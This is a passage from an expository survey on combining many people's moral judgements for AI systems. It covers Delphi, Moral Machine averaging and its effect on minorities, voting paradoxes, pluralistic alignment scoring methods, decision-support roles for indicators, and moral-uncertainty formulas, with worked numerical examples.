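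The objection is right about Delphi but does not apply to every text model. A model can read a description several pages long, and it could learn to predict when people would ask for more information, a response for which Reddit has a tag. But a longer input helps only if the people who supplied the judgements also read the longer account. If a model is trained on reactions to eight-word phrases, its training data contain no evidence of what those people would have thought had they known more.

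The next premise is that the average judgement is not a moral standard. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close to the true weight, which a scale could confirm. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such scale, and that treating them like the weight of an ox is a category error. Averages also preserve the prejudices of their time. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could inherit that hostility. Societies abandon such views through argument, but an average contains no reasons for people to dispute.

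Jiang and colleagues respond by comparing moral judgements to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that if moral truths exist, the average of many judgements may approach them, and if morality is a human construction, the average is a first sketch of it. They take no position on which is correct. But even if there is a true answer, averaging does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share. The team accepts that this is a serious limitation and therefore wants principles to constrain the results.

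Delphi's makers have a stronger reply to a related objection, that conflicting judgements must produce a self-contradictory ethics. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise some of them until they fit together, so the conflict is no obstacle in principle. Delphi does not carry out this revision, as its makers acknowledge, so the reply defends what someone might build from its predictions rather than Delphi itself.

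The last premise is that Delphi's verdicts are prescriptions, whatever its makers intend. Talat and colleagues add that nobody is accountable for these verdicts. The workers who labelled the examples have no control over how the model uses them, and no person or company holds the "common sense" in its output. So someone harmed by an automated decision would have nobody to dispute it with.

Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing any of them. They reject using Delphi as a moral authority and recommend regulation to prevent it. The comparison fails because Delphi returned judgements such as "it's rude" without giving a percentage or saying whom the researchers had asked. A survey reports what percentage of people in a country disapprove of something, and a reader can disagree with them.

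This fault is easy to correct. An output such as "about 70 per cent of the American online workers asked would call this rude" is a description, and it keeps information that a single label discards. Talat and colleagues themselves observe that such a model can at best give the result of polling the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. Much of the third objection does not apply to a model that reports its results this way. The rest applies once a machine acts on the 70 per cent, because the machine is then making a decision that affects someone, as well as reporting a statistic.

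### Newer models

General-purpose language models can now do Delphi's task without special training. In an early comparison in the journal version, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent, well below Delphi's 92.8 per cent. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that general training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgements.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Delphi was trained on more than a million examples from the same datasets, while the GPT models were given none, so Delphi had also learned how the workers used the labels. Eating apples, for instance, is labelled "up to the individual", not "good". Giving GPT-3 thirty examples raised its average score on the two-way labels from 60 to about 76 per cent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 would do.

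Even a higher score would need careful interpretation. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can establish whether an AI system is ethical. Marking an answer as morally correct assumes that moral facts exist independently of opinion, which AI researchers are rarely entitled to assume. They recommend speaking of values instead of ethics, and stating whose values they are. A test of prediction can do this by naming the group whose answers count as correct. It then measures how well a model knows that group's opinions, and a model could get full marks even if those opinions were bigoted.

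Recent models seem to predict the majority view better than the extent of disagreement. On the kidney questions that Dickerson and colleagues used, for example, GPT-4o went against the majority far less often than people did. GPT-4o was making its own choices, not predicting people's, so asking it directly for percentages might have produced better estimates. But a developer who asked it the same questions many times and counted the answers would have concluded that almost nobody disagreed.

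Accuracy scores can hide a model's failure to predict disagreement. If people split 55 to 45 on a question, a model that gives the majority's answer with complete certainty is scored as correct, though it mispredicts the judgement of 45% of people. A better test would compare the predicted percentages with the real ones, separately for each country and for contested cases. ETHICS cannot provide this test because it deliberately leaves out divisive questions.

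## Combining judgements that disagree

A text model may predict that 55 per cent of people would blame someone and 45 per cent would not. A machine that has to act on this prediction still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one result. Averages, votes and lotteries are aggregation rules, and they can lead to different actions from the same judgements.

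### Averaging first, then voting

The crash system by Noothigattu and colleagues uses an average and then a vote. It draws on 18 million comparisons, about 14 for each visitor to the Moral Machine. The software describes each outcome of a crash with 23 numbers, such as how many girls would die, whether the victims are passengers and whether they were crossing legally. For each visitor, it looks for the 23 weights that make that visitor's choices most probable, using the same formula as in the example of the athlete and his dog.

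Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) improves these estimates by assuming that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a group average. The model also learns which weights go together, since someone who cares a great deal about infants probably cares about pregnant women too. The researchers gave it eight answers from each person and tested it on the next five. Its predictions improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128, whereas those of models fitted to each person alone did not. The drawback is that someone with unusual views who answers few questions will look more like the rest of the group than they are.

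Noothigattu's system then averages the weights. If three visitors' models add −0.1, −0.3 and −0.8 to an outcome's score for a child's death, the summary model adds −0.4. The designers do this in advance because a car has a split second to decide and cannot run 1.3 million models in that time.

When a crash is unavoidable, the software does not have to count votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because someone ranked it higher. Nearly all familiar rules qualify, including plurality, in which the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The car therefore only has to compute one weighted sum per outcome and choose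 the outcome with the largest.

The theorem makes the choice of voting rule seem unimportant because of a modelling assumption. In the summary model, the bell curve for an outcome has the same centre and spread for everyone, which treats all disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If outcome a has a higher centre than outcome b, then any ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped, so no sensible rule could prefer b.

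Real populations can split into camps. Suppose that 40 per cent of people rank three outcomes a, b, c, 35 per cent rank them c, b, a, and the other 25 per cent rank them b, c, a. Plurality picks a, with 40 per cent of first places. The Borda count picks b, which gets 125 points per 100 voters against 95 for c and 80 for a. The choice of rule matters here, and a single bell curve per outcome cannot represent the split. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using a mixture of summary models, but their theorem would not cover it.

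The first of two tests used simulated voters, whose true weights were known. With 20 voters, 10 features and 5 outcomes per dilemma, weights learned from 30 comparisons per voter gave the same winner as the true weights in 84.3 per cent of dilemmas, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4 per cent. Visitors to the Moral Machine each made fewer than 15 comparisons, involving more than 20 features.

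Nobody knows the visitors' true weights, so the test on the real data covered only the averaging step. In 3,000 dilemmas, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count among the individual models. The two matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. This shows that averaging loses little compared with a vote among the models, but it cannot show that the models represent the visitors or that the chosen outcomes are right.

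### How losing options can change the winner

Noothigattu and colleagues also wanted their system to be stable, meaning that the winner still wins after some losing options drop out. The Borda count alone does not guarantee this. In their example, half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. An option gets 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second and so on down to 0. Taking one voter of each kind, x wins with 4 + 2 = 6 points, ahead of y with 1 + 4 = 5, u with 4, w with 3 and v with 2. If u and v drop out, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1, so y wins with 1 + 2 = 3 points to x's 2 + 0 = 2.

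Removing u and v, which were both losing, changes the rankings to x, y, w and y, w, x, and a first place is now worth only 2 points. Option y gets 1 + 2 = 3, x gets 2 + 0 = 2 and w gets 1. So y now wins, although no voter has changed their mind. Both groups rank u and v directly below x, like two slightly worse versions of it, and they had helped x by pushing y down the first group's list.

The bell-curve assumption prevents this in the crash system, but it can happen with the Bradley-Terry model, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If each option has its own score and the data cover all pairs, the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores. This is why the kidney patients' scores gave the same order as the number of comparisons they had won. It also means that adding new kinds of patient to the survey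 could reverse the order of two existing ones.

This problem affects language models more, because their training compares answers that a model has written, and the model may write the same answer ten times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

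### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step on its own. They imagined a population of two groups in which everyone within a group has the same weights, and asked how often the averaged weights side with the minority when the groups disagree.

Suppose that crash outcomes differ only in how well they protect the car's passengers and how well they protect pedestrians who obey the signals. A majority of 70 per cent of people care only about passengers, so their weights are (1, 0). The other 30 per cent care only about those pedestrians, so their weights are (0, 1). Drawn as arrows, the majority's weights point east and the minority's point north. The average across everyone is (0.7, 0.3), which points 23.2 degrees north of east.

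Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. Two sets of weights then disagree in a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The two groups' weights are 90 degrees apart, so they disagree in half of all cases. The average is 23.2 degrees from the majority's weights, so its judgement differs from the majority's in 23.2/180 of cases, and in all of these it matches the minority's. The minority therefore gets its way in 23.2/90, or about 26 per cent, of the contested cases, a little less than its share of the population.

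The gap widens as the groups' preferences diverge. If the minority's weights are (−0.87, 0.5), its arrow is 150 degrees from the majority's, and the minority would rather sacrifice passengers than protect them. The average is (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 13 per cent, of contested cases. If the two groups want exactly opposite things, the average points the same way as the majority's arrow and the minority never wins.

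This is not necessarily unfair. The average matches the minority's judgement whenever the minority's stake in a case is more than 7/3 of the majority's, so the minority wins the cases that matter most to it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that averaging also produces the greatest total welfare if everyone's scores measure welfare on the same scale. But surveys of choices give little reason to think that they do.

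Feffer's calculation gives every arrow the same length, but Noothigattu's system averages the weights without rescaling them. Its model assumes the same random spread for everyone, so it gives very consistent respondents larger weights, and they count for more in the average. If the minority in the 90-degree case had weights five times as large, the average would be (0.7, 1.5) and the minority would win 72 per cent of contested cases. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes the general problem, that a sum of utilities favours small groups with strong opinions, and notes that philosophers call it fanaticism. In a crash survey, someone's weights might be larger only because they always applied the same simple rule.

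### Misreporting

Averages also reward people for exaggerating. In the 90-degree case, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0), as if it wanted the car to aim for pedestrians who obey the signals. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the majority contributes (0.63, −0.30) and the minority contributes (0, 0.30), so the average is (0.63, 0), which points in the same direction as the majority's real view. This cancels the minority's influence completely, and the minority can't counter it, because its report of (0, 1) already pulls the average as far towards its view as any report could.

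Feffer and colleagues proved that this holds generally for two groups. Whenever the reports settle, so that neither group could gain by changing its own, the majority wins every contested case. With a 30 per cent minority, the reports can settle as long as the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, each group always has a reason to respond to the other's latest report. Each person only needs to know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average, so the members of a group do not have to conspire.

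Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, because most were answering out of curiosity. They also chose between crashes, which made it harder to exaggerate their preferences than if they had typed in weights. If a carmaker announced that the next survey would determine how its cars behave, people would have a reason to lie, and lobby groups could tell their members how to answer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by misreporting if the system takes a separate majority vote on every case, or picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. With Feffer's two groups, the minority loses every contested case under majority voting but wins 30 per cent of them on average under the random pick, whatever the angle. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who find the random pick unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and, once the draw is over,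 ignores everybody else.

### A proportional average

A fixed set of weights can also give a minority its share. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) averages the angles between people's weights instead of the weights themselves. With two groups, the result lies 30 per cent of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's. That is 27 degrees in the 90-degree case and 45 in the 150-degree case. The minority wins exactly 30 per cent of contested cases in both.

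Their general guarantee covers any number of groups, but it is weaker than this example suggests. It ensures that each group agrees with the rule in at least as large a share of comparisons as its share of the population, counting the easy comparisons on which everybody agrees. It also depends on Feffer's assumption that differences between outcomes point equally often in every direction, although the angular average still gave proportional results in simulations without that assumption.

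Baharav and colleagues tried five methods on 137 sets of weights learned from Moral Machine answers. The weights were similar, on average 21 degrees apart and never more than 54. All five methods matched the worst-served voter's choice in about 81 per cent of comparisons, so the problem that Feffer described hardly arose. They then kept only the two features on which the voters differed most, which spread the weights in every direction. With these two features, ordinary averaging gave the worst-served voter 0.4 times a proportional share, and the angular average gave 1.9 times.

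One voter in 137, however, has a proportional share of only 0.7 per cent of comparisons, so even the angular average agreed with that voter only about 1.4 per cent of the time. A method that ranks ten outcomes together, and reduces voters' influence each time a place in the ranking matches their preference, agreed about 22 per cent of the time. A kidney exchange could use this method to rank patients, but it is of little use to a car that must decide what to do in a single crash.

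Proportionality can also make the car give most weight to a consideration that neither group cares about. If the majority wants only to protect passengers and the minority wants only to sacrifice them, the angular average lies 54 degrees from the majority's arrow, with weights of 0.59 for passengers and 0.81 for pedestrians who obey the signals. The minority gets its 30 per cent because of the weight on these pedestrians.

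### Cycles, Arrow's theorem and the three judges

All these methods start from scores. A designer who distrusts scores might use only people's rankings, but majority preferences can then form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose that three groups of equal size rank three outcomes, from best to worst, as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two-thirds of people prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a.

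The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions together. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings and always return a consistent one. If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must do so too, which is called the weak Pareto principle. The combined ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may always prevail. Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce circles, and the Borda count fails the third because it lets u and v affect the contest between x and y. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not establish the broader conclusion that *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) draws from it, that no coherent definition of society's best interest can be fair,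 consistent and non-dictatorial. Averaging people's scores meets all four conditions, but this assumes that one person's scores are comparable with another's. Majority voting also meets them when a car has only two possible outcomes.

A system can fail even the weak Pareto principle, which seems the easiest of Arrow's conditions to meet. Averaging individual models satisfies it, because if every person's weighted sum is higher for one outcome, so is the average. But developers of language models usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one scoring model to them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if this model is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank one answer above another although every person preferred the other. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous preference wrong. The attribute-based kidney scores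 came from a model of this kind.

Majorities can also contradict themselves about a single case, as in this example from legal theory. A court must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Judge Adams thinks that both conditions hold, so the defendant is liable. Judge Brown thinks that the contract was valid but that the defendant didn't break it. Judge Clark thinks that the defendant broke the agreement but that it was never valid. Two of the three judges think the contract was valid, two think the defendant broke it, and two think the defendant is not liable, so the majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always avoid this if it accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats all people and all questions alike. A system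 like Delphi, which learns the answer to each question separately, could therefore contradict itself even if everyone who supplied its data were consistent. A system can avoid the problem by taking votes only on the considerations and computing its verdicts from them, or by taking votes only on verdicts. The designer has to choose between these methods, because in this example the court would find the defendant liable by the first and not liable by the second.

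### One question, several ways to answer it

Pluralistic alignment is recent work on making AI models reflect several moral views instead of one. A single hypothetical example makes its methods easier to compare. Suppose a nurse asks a language model whether to report a colleague's medication error, which harmed nobody, and 100 people have judged three possible pieces of advice. Seventy belong to a group that usually puts rules first, and thirty to a group that usually puts loyalty first.

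| Advice | People who like it best | Approval, rules group | Approval, loyalty group | Approval, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report it today | 59 | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Give the colleague a day to report it, then do so yourself | 23 | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| Say nothing | 18 | 10% | 60% | 25% |

Counting either first choices or approvals gives "report it today", and every nurse who asks gets this advice. Training can produce the same uniformity even if nobody chose it. In the standard formula, given by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score × strength), where strength is a setting. If 59 people prefer reporting today and 41 prefer waiting, the Bradley-Terry scores differ by ln(59/41) = 0.36. With a strength of 10, training multiplies the odds of "report it today" by about 38, so a model that began with no preference would recommend it 97 per cent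 of the time.

**Keeping the whole distribution.** The model could instead preserve the disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) sets out a classification that many researchers use. An "Overton" model presents the full range of reasonable views, a "steerable" model adopts the outlook that someone selects, and a "distributional" model matches the spread of opinion in a population. An Overton model would explain all three pieces of advice to the nurse, perhaps with the percentages. That works for advice, because the nurse still decides. It would not help an AI agent that runs the hospital's reporting system, because the agent must either file the report or not.

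A steerable model avoids combining opinions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes recent work in which different stakeholders set their own targets, so the hospital might choose the strict advice for its own staff. This works best when a decision affects only the people who chose the setting. But a medication error also affects patients and the colleague, who did not choose the setting.

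**Choosing at random in proportion to support.** A model that drew its answers at random would advise about 59 nurses in 100 to report today, 23 to wait and 18 to stay silent. Over many cases, each view would be followed in proportion to its support, much as when Freedman drew kidney weights at random. But two nurses in identical situations could get opposite advice for no reason anybody could give them, and a nurse who dislikes the answer can ask again. The objection is stronger for an agent that acts on its answers, because whether the colleague is investigated would then depend on chance.

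Halpern and colleagues discuss a different kind of lottery, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it in a majority vote. If opinion runs in a balanced circle, each of three options gets a one-third chance. In the nurse's case, 59 people prefer reporting today to either alternative, so this lottery chooses it every time. The method settles majority circles without an arbitrary choice, but it gives the minority's preferred option no chance when the majority is clear.

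**Scoring agreement across opposed groups.** The 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project scored each option by multiplying the two groups' approval rates. Reporting today gets 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, waiting a day gets 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and saying nothing gets 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. Waiting a day scores highest by a wide margin, although fewer people approve of it than of reporting today, and only 23 like it best.

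X, formerly Twitter, uses a more elaborate score to decide which user-written corrections to show beneath posts. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the system, called Community Notes, publishes a note only if it wins support across political camps. Its formula predicts how user u will rate note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the user tends to be, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. The product of the positions accounts for people liking notes from their own side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own score. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X publishes a note if i_n reaches 0.40.

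We can simplify the nurse's case by leaving out μ and i_u and putting the rules group at +1 and the loyalty group at −1. The advice to report today must then satisfy i + f = 0.9 and i − f = 0.2, so i = 0.55. Waiting a day scores 0.70 and saying nothing scores 0.35. Each score is the midpoint between the two groups' approval rates, so a group of 30 counts as much as a group of 70. The real system also penalises large note scores five times as heavily as large positions, so it explains ratings by political sympathy where possible.

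This method guards against one camp taking over, but it can suppress correct answers that one camp dislikes. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that 74 per cent of accurate notes on election misinformation never gathered enough agreement for X to publish them. A system that scores moral judgements would have the same fault if one group's disapproval came from prejudice. The result also depends on how the designer divides people. X's system, for example, places everyone on a single scale. If the nurse's advisers had disagreed mainly by age, the same opinions could have produced different scores.

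A minority could instead have a limited veto. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose rules that return a list of acceptable options and leave the final choice to a later step. In their basic veto rule, a group with 30 per cent of the population can exclude an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it. With three pieces of advice, only two, or 67 per cent, can rank above the worst, so the loyalty group could not exclude reporting today even if it were unanimous. With a fourth, 75 per cent of the options would rank above the worst, and the group could exclude it. Whoever writes the list can therefore affect whether a minority has a veto by changing the number of options.

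**Deliberation before counting.** People can also discuss the question before anyone counts their judgements. Someone in the loyalty group may not know that hospitals use such reports to find medicines with confusing labels, and may accept reporting today once they learn this. Discussion can help even if everyone keeps their favourite. Suppose all 100 people come to see the three pieces of advice as running from strict to lenient, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Then majorities cannot prefer one option to a second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

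Feffer and colleagues think systems that collect many people's views may need channels for debate as well as better formulas, and Halpern and colleagues mention AI mediators that help groups find common ground. There are reasons for caution, since a chatbot and a forum's percentages swayed people's judgements in the studies by Teng and Chen. Discussion may also fail to bring agreement, and the organisers would then need a rule for counting judgements.

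*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these methods express different moral priorities, and that predictive accuracy alone should not decide between them in high-stakes settings. It adds that safety limits also change the result, so developers should report what they excluded and who decided to exclude it. Suppose the developer bars the model from advising silence, because many hospitals require nurses to report errors. If the model then rescales the remaining first choices, waiting a day gets 23/82, or 28 per cent. If the developer instead asks everyone again, and the 18 people who favoured silence now choose waiting, that option gets 41 per cent.

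## Ways a machine can use an indicator

After combining people's judgements, a designer must still decide what the software does with the result. If 69 per cent of people think a nurse should report a colleague's error today, a hospital's software could file the report itself, ask a manager first, or show the nurse the figure. The harm from a wrong figure depends heavily on which of these the software does.

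Suppose a hospital uses software to decide who gets an operation when another patient cancels. The software scores each waiting patient's medical benefit from 0 to 10. The hospital has also surveyed the public, and most respondents would give some priority to parents of young children. The software could use the survey result in any of five ways.

| Role | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Breaking ties | Picks the patient with the greatest medical benefit, and prefers a parent only if two patients have the same score |
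| Term in the objective | Adds 1.5 points to every parent's score and picks the highest total |
| Limit | Excludes any choice that most people would find unacceptable, then picks the greatest medical benefit from the rest |
| Trigger for asking a human | Picks by medical benefit, but passes the case to a doctor if the public would be closely divided |
| Advice only | Shows a doctor the scores and the survey result, and the doctor picks |

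### What happens when the indicator is wrong

A wrong indicator usually does least harm as a tie-breaker. Even if the preference for parents came from a badly worded question, nobody with a greater medical benefit loses an operation because of it. But the same people lose every tie, and their losses can add up, as they did for the old heavy drinkers in the simulated kidney exchange. Scores in whole points produce many more ties than scores with two decimals, so a designer who rounds the medical scores lets the survey decide more cases.

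When the indicator is a term in the objective, it affects every comparison between a parent and someone without children. If a better survey would have given parents 0.5 points instead of 1.5, the software picks the wrong patient whenever the person without children leads by between 0.5 and 1.5 points on the other terms. Nothing alerts the hospital to these mistakes, because there is always a highest total.

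A limit that is too strict makes the software reject acceptable choices. If it rejects every choice, the designer needs a fallback, and doing nothing may be as bad as any of the rejected options. A limit that is too lax lets a bad choice through, but the software picks that choice only if it also scores best on medical benefit. Because both safeguards have to fail, limits are useful against rare disasters. They are much less reliable for cases near the cut-off, where a change of wording can reverse the result, as in Chen and Xie's trolley experiment.

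When software uses the indicator to decide whether to consult a doctor, errors make it ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones. Unnecessary questions take up the doctor's time, and a doctor who gets fifty a day may start approving them without reading them. Failing to ask is more dangerous, because the software then acts alone on a case people disagree about. This is a particular risk if a language model estimates the disagreement, since such models tend to underestimate it. Asking also takes time, so it is not possible in emergencies such as a car's brakes failing.

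When a machine gives advice, a doctor still makes the decision and may know something about the patient that the survey didn't cover. A wrong figure then does harm only if the doctor follows it, but the Reddit experiment by Chen, Shin and colleagues showed that people do follow such figures. If every doctor in a country sees the same number, an error could push thousands of decisions in the same direction, while each doctor believes the choice was their own.

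### A score with a grey band

A single score can serve as both a limit and a trigger. In *Moral Compass*, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues (2025) designed one that sorts actions into morally right, wrong and grey. They collected posts describing a moral problem from 28 Reddit forums and removed unsuitable ones by hand, which left 13,576 cases. Language models then extracted 13 features from each case, including the action's consequences, the intention behind it, and the ethical principles it upheld or violated, and gave numerical scores for five of the features.

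The score of an action is a weighted sum:

score = α × consequences + β × principles + γ × intention.

Each of the three inputs runs from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The team links consequences to consequentialism, principles to virtue ethics and intention to deontology, although many philosophers would link principles to deontology and intention to virtue. The paper's definition also swaps the theories that β and γ are attached to in its worked examples. The formula here follows the worked examples.

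The designer chooses the weights to suit the field and its favoured theories. An action is right if its score is above a threshold, wrong if it is below minus the threshold, and grey in between. The threshold is a default value for the field plus the standard deviation of the three weighted terms, so the grey band is wider when the terms differ more. Ethicists approved default values for 17 fields, including 0.2 for medical ethics.

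The main example is the trolley problem, which the team treats as medical ethics because lives are at stake. A trolley will kill five people on one path or one person on the other. The weights, based on experts' advice, are 0.6 for consequences, 0.3 for principles and 0.1 for intention.

| Path | Consequences | Principles | Intention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people die | −0.8 | −0.7 | 1 | −0.48 − 0.21 + 0.10 = −0.59 |
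| One person dies | −0.2 | −0.7 | 1 | −0.12 − 0.21 + 0.10 = −0.23 |

With the default threshold alone, both paths would be wrong. Aijaz and colleagues add 0.20 for the first path and 0.06 for the second, which gives thresholds of about 0.40 and 0.26. Letting five people die is then wrong, and letting one die is grey. However, these adjustments are correct only if the intention term is −0.1, and the scores use +0.1. Using +0.1 throughout gives adjustments of about 0.29 and 0.16 and thresholds of about 0.49 and 0.36, which leaves both labels unchanged.

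The weights matter much more. If a designer reverses them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the five deaths score −0.08 − 0.21 + 0.60 = 0.31 and the single death scores −0.02 − 0.21 + 0.60 = 0.37. With the default threshold of 0.2, both paths would go from wrong to right. The wider thresholds, now about 0.64 and 0.62, make both grey. So whether letting five people die is labelled wrong depends on the chosen weights. The ranking does not, because the paths differ only in their consequences and any positive weight on consequences favours the single death. A machine that picks the higher score would therefore act the same way under both sets of weights, but one that uses the labels as a limit would refuse to let the five die only under the first set.

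The widening band can also prevent the software from labelling a catastrophe wrong. Suppose an action has the worst possible consequences (−1) but violates no principle and involves no intention either way, so the other two inputs are 0. With equal weights of one third, its score is −0.33. The standard deviation of the terms is 0.19, so the threshold is 0.39 and the software labels the action grey. At this default, terrible consequences alone can make the software label an action wrong only if their weight is above about 0.47. This may be acceptable if a human reviews grey cases. If the software forbids only actions it labels wrong, it will allow catastrophes that a limit ought to stop.

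The inputs are another source of error. The best of five language models differed from human scorers by 0.2 on average, and eight ethicists checked the models' work on only 32 cases. In the trolley example, if the correct inputs for the five deaths were −0.6 for consequences and −0.5 for principles, the score would be −0.41 and the threshold 0.43. Input errors of ordinary size can therefore change this label from wrong to grey.

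In another of the team's examples, a doctor can save either a close friend or a sworn enemy. Saving the friend scores −0.26 and is classed as grey, while saving the enemy scores −0.64 and is classed as wrong. Most of the difference comes from the intention input, which is 0.6 for saving the friend and −0.8 for saving the enemy. But saving an enemy does not seem to require a bad intention. If the input were 0.6 in both cases, saving the enemy would score −0.22, slightly better than saving the friend.

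Public opinion plays only a small part in this. Reddit users supplied the cases. The team compared the models' verdicts on 1,000 of them with the top comments and reported close agreement, but gave no percentage. Experts suggested the weights and approved the default thresholds. Strictly speaking, the score is not an indicator, because nobody estimated it from many people's judgements. Aijaz and colleagues plan to improve the weights with machine learning, and people's verdicts on the cases would be an obvious source of data.

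### Opinion shares as credences

Philosophers have a more developed theory of how to act on conflicting moral views, which they devised for a single person who is unsure what is right. A credence is that person's degree of confidence in a moral theory, between 0 and 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an action, written as a number. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that if the theories' numbers are comparable, the person should maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means choosing the action a with the highest value of

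C₁ × W₁(a) + C₂ × W₂(a) + …,

where C₁ is the credence in the first theory and W₁(a) is the action's choiceworthiness according to it. It is the standard rule for decisions under uncertainty about facts, with moral theories in place of possible facts. MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat chickens may not even know whether the doubt concerns what chickens experience or which experiences matter morally.

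Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who could donate to an effective malaria charity or help close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which the charity is worth 1,000 and the family 10, and 0.6 in a theory of special obligations, on which the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 for the charity and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 for the family. So the winner should give to the charity, although the theory that favours the family is more probable.

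The result depends on the units. If we divide the impartial theory's numbers by 100, the charity is worth 10 and the family 0.1. The charity is still worth 100 times as much as the family, and all the theory's comparisons between actions are unchanged, just as distances are unchanged by switching from centimetres to metres. But the charity's expected choiceworthiness is now 28 and the family's is 36, so the winner should help the family. Dividing by any number greater than 33 reverses the choice.

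MacAskill and colleagues show why it is difficult to use an action that two theories value equally as a common unit. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts this as 9, whatever the person's age. A prioritarian, who cares more about gains to people who are worse off, might value a life at the square root of the years lived. For a 16-year-old, the gain is then √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit would equal 9 utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, the gain is √73 − √64 = 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5. The exchange rate between the theories therefore depends on the age of the person whose life is extended.

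Makins's solution is to ask how much the person would want each option if a given theory were true. All the numbers then come from one person's wishes and share one scale. This may work for a lottery winner, but a machine that serves the public has no single person to ask. If its designers asked many people, they would have to decide whether one person's 10 means the same as another's.

Some researchers weight each moral theory by its support in society instead of by a person's confidence in it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room it can see a collapsed person. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside. Under a utilitarian theory with 99 per cent support, going left is worth −1 and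 going right is worth −2, because going left saves two people on average. Under a theory of absolute duties with 1 per cent support, going left is worth −10,000, because the robot would be abandoning someone it can see, and going right is worth −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, although the theory with 99 per cent support favours going left.

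A person who gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that an act is a terrible wrong may be wise to avoid it, just as people wear seat belts against unlikely crashes. But a rule that always lets a view win, even when 99 per cent of a society confidently rejects it, is hard to defend as a way of respecting public opinion. A designer who takes a philosophical formula for handling a person's moral uncertainty and applies it to survey results loses much of the original argument for it.

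Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with the median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme valuations at each end. The median sends the robot to the left-hand room, and they prove that it always avoids the problem as they define it. However, it can ignore a large minority. Suppose that 51 per cent support a theory on which action B is slightly wrong and action A is fine, and 49 per cent support one on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. The median favours A, but most people would probably see B as the safer choice.

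### Treating theories as voters

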